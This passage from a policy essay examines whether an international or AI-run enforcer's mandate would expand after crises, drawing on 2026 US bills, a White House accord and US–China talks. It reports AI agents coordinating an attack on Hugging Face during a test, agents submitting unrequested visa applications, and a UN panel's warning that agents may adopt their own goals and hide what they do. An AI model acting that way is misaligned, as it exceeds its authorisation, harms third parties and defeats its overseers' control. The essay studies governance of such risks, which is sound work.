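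A human-run agency with a single rule can face the same pressure. To enforce a limit on training, it has to know where the large clusters of chips are. If developers learn to spread a training run across hundreds of small sites, the agency has to monitor small sites too, and many more people have to admit inspectors even though the rule hasn't changed.

### Four steps

An enforcer gains a lasting task only if a crisis occurs, the enforcer looks able to help, its principals agree to extend its mandate, and the extension survives.

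Suppose the enforcer looks useful in half of all crises, its principals then agree to an extension 30 percent of the time, and 60 percent of those extensions last. Only 9 percent of crises would leave it with a lasting new task. But over ten independent crises, the chance of at least one would be 61 percent. If the principal were a single national government that agreed to extensions twice as often, the chance would be 86 percent.

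These percentages are invented, and real crises are not independent. A government that rejects an extension on principle after one crisis will probably reject one after the next, which makes a long run without extensions more likely than in the example. The example still helps distinguish the prediction that every crisis will expand the mandate from the prediction that some crisis eventually will, which requires far less evidence.

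### Will the enforcer look useful?

Serious AI incidents already seem to be common. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nearly 700 of these agents, which are programs that can carry out long tasks on their own, coordinated the attack, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). Agents developed by Anthropic submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department during testing between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

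A competent enforcer might prevent many crises, which would give governments fewer occasions to extend its mandate. A failure would give them a stronger reason to extend it. The IAEA gained broader inspection powers under the Additional Protocol after it missed Iraq's secret nuclear program. If AI follows the same pattern, the enforcer's mandate will grow most after it has performed badly, provided governments blame its lack of powers rather than its staff.

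People also have to believe that an incident calls for new authority. In October 2026 more than 400 scientists proposed an international body to set standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. But their letter described some recent incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who did not sign, sees these incidents mainly as engineering failures, Arab48 (2026) reports. If governments agree with him, they may decide that ordinary security rules are enough.

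The UN's scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 independent experts, was more alarmed by the same attack. It accepted that OpenAI had neglected basic security, but considered it more serious that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do, according to Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026). Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together outside a laboratory, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

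The two views are compatible. A locked network would have stopped the July attack, whatever the agents' goals, but it would not stop agents that a company has deliberately connected to the internet. A government can therefore accept that the July attack was preventable and still want an enforcer for later attacks.

Whether an enforcer looks able to help depends partly on its equipment. An enforcer that can only measure how many calculations a group of chips performs can detect an illegal training run, but not a legally trained model breaking into a bank. The UN panel thinks the problem for governments is moving from models to agents, so an enforcer built to watch training may look irrelevant in the next crisis.

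Limited technical capability is probably a better safeguard than a narrow legal text, because governments can change a text faster than they can build new sensors. The safeguard won't last if they are willing to pay for an upgrade, and an AI enforcer as capable as Goertzel's would hardly have it at all. A system that could watch the whole internet for dangerous AI could also look for terrorists, tax evaders or carriers of a new virus, and in an emergency those in charge of it would find it hard to explain why it should not.

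Governments might also give the new task to another body. During the first wave of Covid-19, organizations with large secretariats were more likely to take on new tasks, which would favor an established enforcer. But many bodies already want a part in governing AI. In September, Canada's AI minister discussed with other G7 ministers a "technology stability council" that would assess models, separate from the body the scientists proposed a month later. In the US House of Representatives, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Such rivalry makes it less likely that one enforcer will collect every new task, but governments' total authority over AI could still grow, since several agencies may each gain a power.

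### Will rival powers agree?

An international enforcer could hardly gain much authority over the United States or China without their consent, and the two have signaled different wishes. President Trump told an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", and added that the United States would not allow it, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). The same day, President Xi Jinping told Trump that their countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

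Global Times is Chinese state media, and Xi risks little by calling for coordination while Trump is likely to refuse any international regulator. China might be less keen on coordination if an inspector wanted to enter a Chinese data center.

Rivals sometimes build an enforcer together. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. But the treaty let both keep theirs, and most inspections were of other states. An AI enforcer that limited the most advanced models would mainly restrict companies in the United States and China. In that respect, giving it more power would be more like the proposal for compulsory reactor reviews, which failed after Fukushima, than like the Additional Protocol.

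The two countries would find it easier to agree on extensions that burden everybody else, such as checks on smaller countries' data centers or on people who download free models. If an international AI enforcer expands, its new tasks may therefore apply first to those with less power to object, even if the largest developers pose the greatest danger.

A crisis could change what the great powers want. They would be most likely to cooperate after an attack that damaged both countries at once and that neither suspected the other of ordering. If the source was uncertain, each might blame the other and refuse inspections of its laboratories. The same attack could lead to an agreement or a faster race, depending on what investigators found in the first few days.

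A minimal singleton would remove the veto, since no state could overrule it on its few subjects. Rivalry among the major powers would then mainly make the singleton harder to create. Once it existed, whether its mandate grew would depend on who could instruct it. If changing the mandate required every major power's agreement, their rivalry would protect its narrow scope. If one country controlled the singleton, that country could extend the mandate by itself in the next emergency, and other states could do little to stop it.

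### Will the extension survive?

Emergency programs often survive because a few people benefit while many people each pay a little. Rules on advanced AI, by contrast, would at first place most of the direct cost on a handful of very large companies and spread the benefit, a lower risk of disaster, across the population. Those companies would have the money and the motive to campaign for a rollback once the public had calmed down.

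The rules would soon create supporters too. If the law required independent audits, audit firms would depend on them for business. Large developers might also defend expensive rules that kept smaller competitors out, but the main American proposals exempt smaller developers, which gives large ones less reason to do so.

Kreuder-Sonnen's theory is that an emergency power lasts when it seems necessary and effective. An AI enforcer may struggle to seem effective, because an enforcer that prevents a disaster can rarely prove that it did. The ECB could point to falling borrowing costs, but an AI enforcer could not count the cyberattacks that agents never made. Its powers could still seem necessary, however, because an AI emergency may have no clear end. SARS was over by July 2003, whereas AI models keep improving, and the UN panel left open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can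 understand them and plan around them. As long as people expect the next model to be more dangerous, they will see little reason to take powers back.

If the danger grows steadily, an enforcer's expansion may not be a ratchet. If its authority rises with the danger, without a retrenchment in between, it is expanding in the ordinary way, perhaps for good reasons.

### What governments did in 2026

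The United States was already working on AI rules before the July attack on Hugging Face. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for government experts to examine advanced models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) links the order to the cybersecurity risks of such models. Also in June, Anthropic published a framework for federal rules, and two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft that later became the FRONTIER Act. Any estimate of the attack's effects has to start from these plans.

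On July 21, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Two days later, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that they cited the attack. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

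The FRONTIER Act would give a similar power to a different department. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm dates the bill to June, but its number, H.R. 9925, is higher than that of the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, so it was probably introduced on or after July 23, and June is the date of the earlier draft. Comparing the two texts would show whether the draft already contained the emergency power. If it did, the attack may have increased support for the power but did not inspire it.

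LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that three senators from both parties were working in September on a safety bill motivated largely by the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon. An insider's warning, like an attack, can evidently move legislators to act.

The White House chose a voluntary approach. On September 29 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord. The companies promised to monitor their models, set up internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and have their boards review the results. On October 4 Trump announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force, named after the term his administration now uses for AI, and gave it 120 days to report. Its broad remit covers risks to finance, energy, farming and the water supply, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches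 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its job is to coordinate federal agencies and make recommendations. Trahan objected that Congress had not authorized it.

The task force soon began to act a little like a regulator. It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its chair, Jay Clayton, said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat". He cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting and said that officials had immediately told Anthropic to help those affected fix their systems. Officials have some influence because companies that depend on the government's goodwill may obey such a request, even though refusing would not break any rule.

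At a meeting on December 3, the companies that signed the accord agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These promises are more specific than the earlier ones but still voluntary.

The United States also proposed an AI incident alert system to China on September 20, while keeping chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026)). Later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a safety channel (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a new AI dialogue had begun (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). But neither country had said publicly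 who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). The Shenzhen meeting brought promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

| Measure | Connection with the AI incidents | Binding power | Position in early December 2026 |
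|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack | Shutdown orders, if it passes | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Began with a draft from June | Emergency orders, if it passes | Trahan is rewriting it |
| White House accord | Includes controls to stop models from hacking | None | Companies have set deadlines |
| Super Intelligence Force | Chair cites the visa applications | None, but it is considering a legal duty to report | Report due in February 2027 |
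| US–China dialogue | Meant to carry warnings of incidents | None known | Details unclear |
| Scientists' international body | Responds to the summer's incidents | None by itself | A proposal |
| US chip rule of November 16 | Concerns China's access to chips | Yes | Issued |

The chip rule is the only measure in the table that already binds anyone. It restricts Chinese developers from renting computing power on advanced chips through data centers abroad. The US Commerce Department issued it during a scandal over Nvidia's chip sales to China, using its existing authority over exports. Rivalry with China therefore led to a binding rule within weeks, while by early December none of the measures prompted by misbehaving AI had given anyone a new legal power.

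This is evidence against the idea that a crisis automatically expands authority. The first half of Higgs's account fits well, because demand for action rose quickly. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports a September AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. But the president did not want a binding law, and without his support Congress could not easily pass one.

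That will still be true when Democrats take over both houses in January. They won at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. They also disagree on what to pass. AP found no consensus on the main ideas, including whether federal rules should replace state rules.

The powers proposed in the FRONTIER Act have grown even though the bill is not yet law. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's new version would expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not accepted the changes by December 1. If this version passes, a study that starts on the day of passage will miss the expansion.

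A bill introduced by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until Congress sets up an agency to protect the public. The pause would put pressure on developers, who would need a regulator before they could resume work, rather than on those who want to keep a power, as an expiry date does. Some developers might accept a hastily designed agency with broad powers.

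No AI enforcer existed in 2026, so evidence from that year can show how readily governments create one but not how readily they extend its mandate. That evidence also covers a short period. IAEA members took six years to agree on the Additional Protocol, and WHO members took two years after SARS to rewrite their regulations.

The voluntary measures may have their main effect in the next crisis. The IAEA's voluntary guidelines on nuclear accidents had little force until Chernobyl, when negotiators quickly turned them into treaties. The accord's audits and the task force's plans for incident reports could likewise become the basis for binding rules. If a more damaging attack occurs in 2027 or 2028, Congress will have several drafts ready, and companies that already comply will find it harder to call the rules unworkable.

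### When a fixed mandate misses a new danger

A narrow mandate can fail to cover even the danger that inspired it. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it covers only systems that a company offers to others. Red-teaming is a test in which people try to make a system misbehave. The attack on Hugging Face began during such a test, and OpenAI had not released the model involved. The Act might therefore not have applied to the attack its sponsors cited when they introduced it.

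Cost thresholds can also become outdated, which would shrink the mandate without a vote. The bill covers a system only if its training used more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices. If the cost of training a given system halved every year, a new system as capable as one that costs $400 million to train today would fall outside the bill in two years.

Anthropic's draft bill comes closer than the others to a deliberately fixed mandate. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

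These limits make a ratchet less likely, because covering any new type of danger would require a new law. They also leave gaps. If trading programs from several companies caused a run on the banks without hacking anything or escaping control, the Commerce Department could not use this power to stop them. The bill would also forbid other federal agencies from suspending the models. Anthropic would be subject to the law, which is a reason to examine the limits carefully but does not make them wrong.

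The harm a fixed mandate does therefore depends heavily on whether another body may handle what the mandate omits. Euro-area governments created a new lending fund in 2010 because the ECB could not lawfully do everything the crisis required. A narrow AI enforcer is much safer if governments remain free to create new bodies in the same way. They are less free to do so if the enforcer's founding law excludes other bodies, as Anthropic's draft partly does, or if the enforcer is a singleton that treats any powerful new agency as a rival.

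Suppose that over thirty years an amendable mandate has a 20 percent chance of leading to a serious abuse of power, and a fixed mandate has a 10 percent chance of leaving a disaster unaddressed. If the disaster would be three times as bad as the abuse, the fixed mandate is the worse choice, because its expected harm is 0.3 times the harm of the abuse, compared with 0.2 for the amendable mandate. If other bodies could prevent half of those disasters, the fixed mandate's expected harm would fall to 0.15 and it would be the better choice. These numbers are made up and leave out other costs of both designs, but two people who agree about the danger of ratchets could still disagree about amendments if they differ on how bad the disasters would be or how often other bodies could prevent them.

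The interpretation of a mandate can also change while its text stays the same. The IMF used half a sentence about the "international monetary system" to justify a good deal of work on banks. Almost any serious misuse of AI involves computers, so an ambitious official could describe much of it as a "cyberattack". The judge in Anthropic's draft matters because the department would have to convince someone outside it that a new danger fits the existing wording. An AI system that interpreted its own mandate would not face that outside check.

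Some options between a fixed mandate and a freely amendable one could partly solve these problems. Legislators could fix the list of dangers but let technical staff update definitions such as the cost of training. They could give an emergency task to a temporary body and let the task lapse unless legislators who had not asked for it voted to renew it, perhaps by a majority that rises with each renewal, as Ackerman proposed. They would also have to keep reviewing older additions, because tasks accumulate when a review covers only the newest. However, a temporary body might lack the enforcer's staff and data, and a slow start could do great harm if an AI system can spread in hours.

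Separate bodies make even more sense when an AI system does the enforcing. If people can add a goal to the system in an emergency, a thief or a usurper may be able to do so too, and people may not know how the new goal will interact with the old ones. Locking the goals prevents this but also preserves any mistake in them. To reduce that problem, Goertzel proposed that his AI Nanny listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its goals. But people who wanted it to take on a new task could make the same appeal, and the AI would decide whether they were right.
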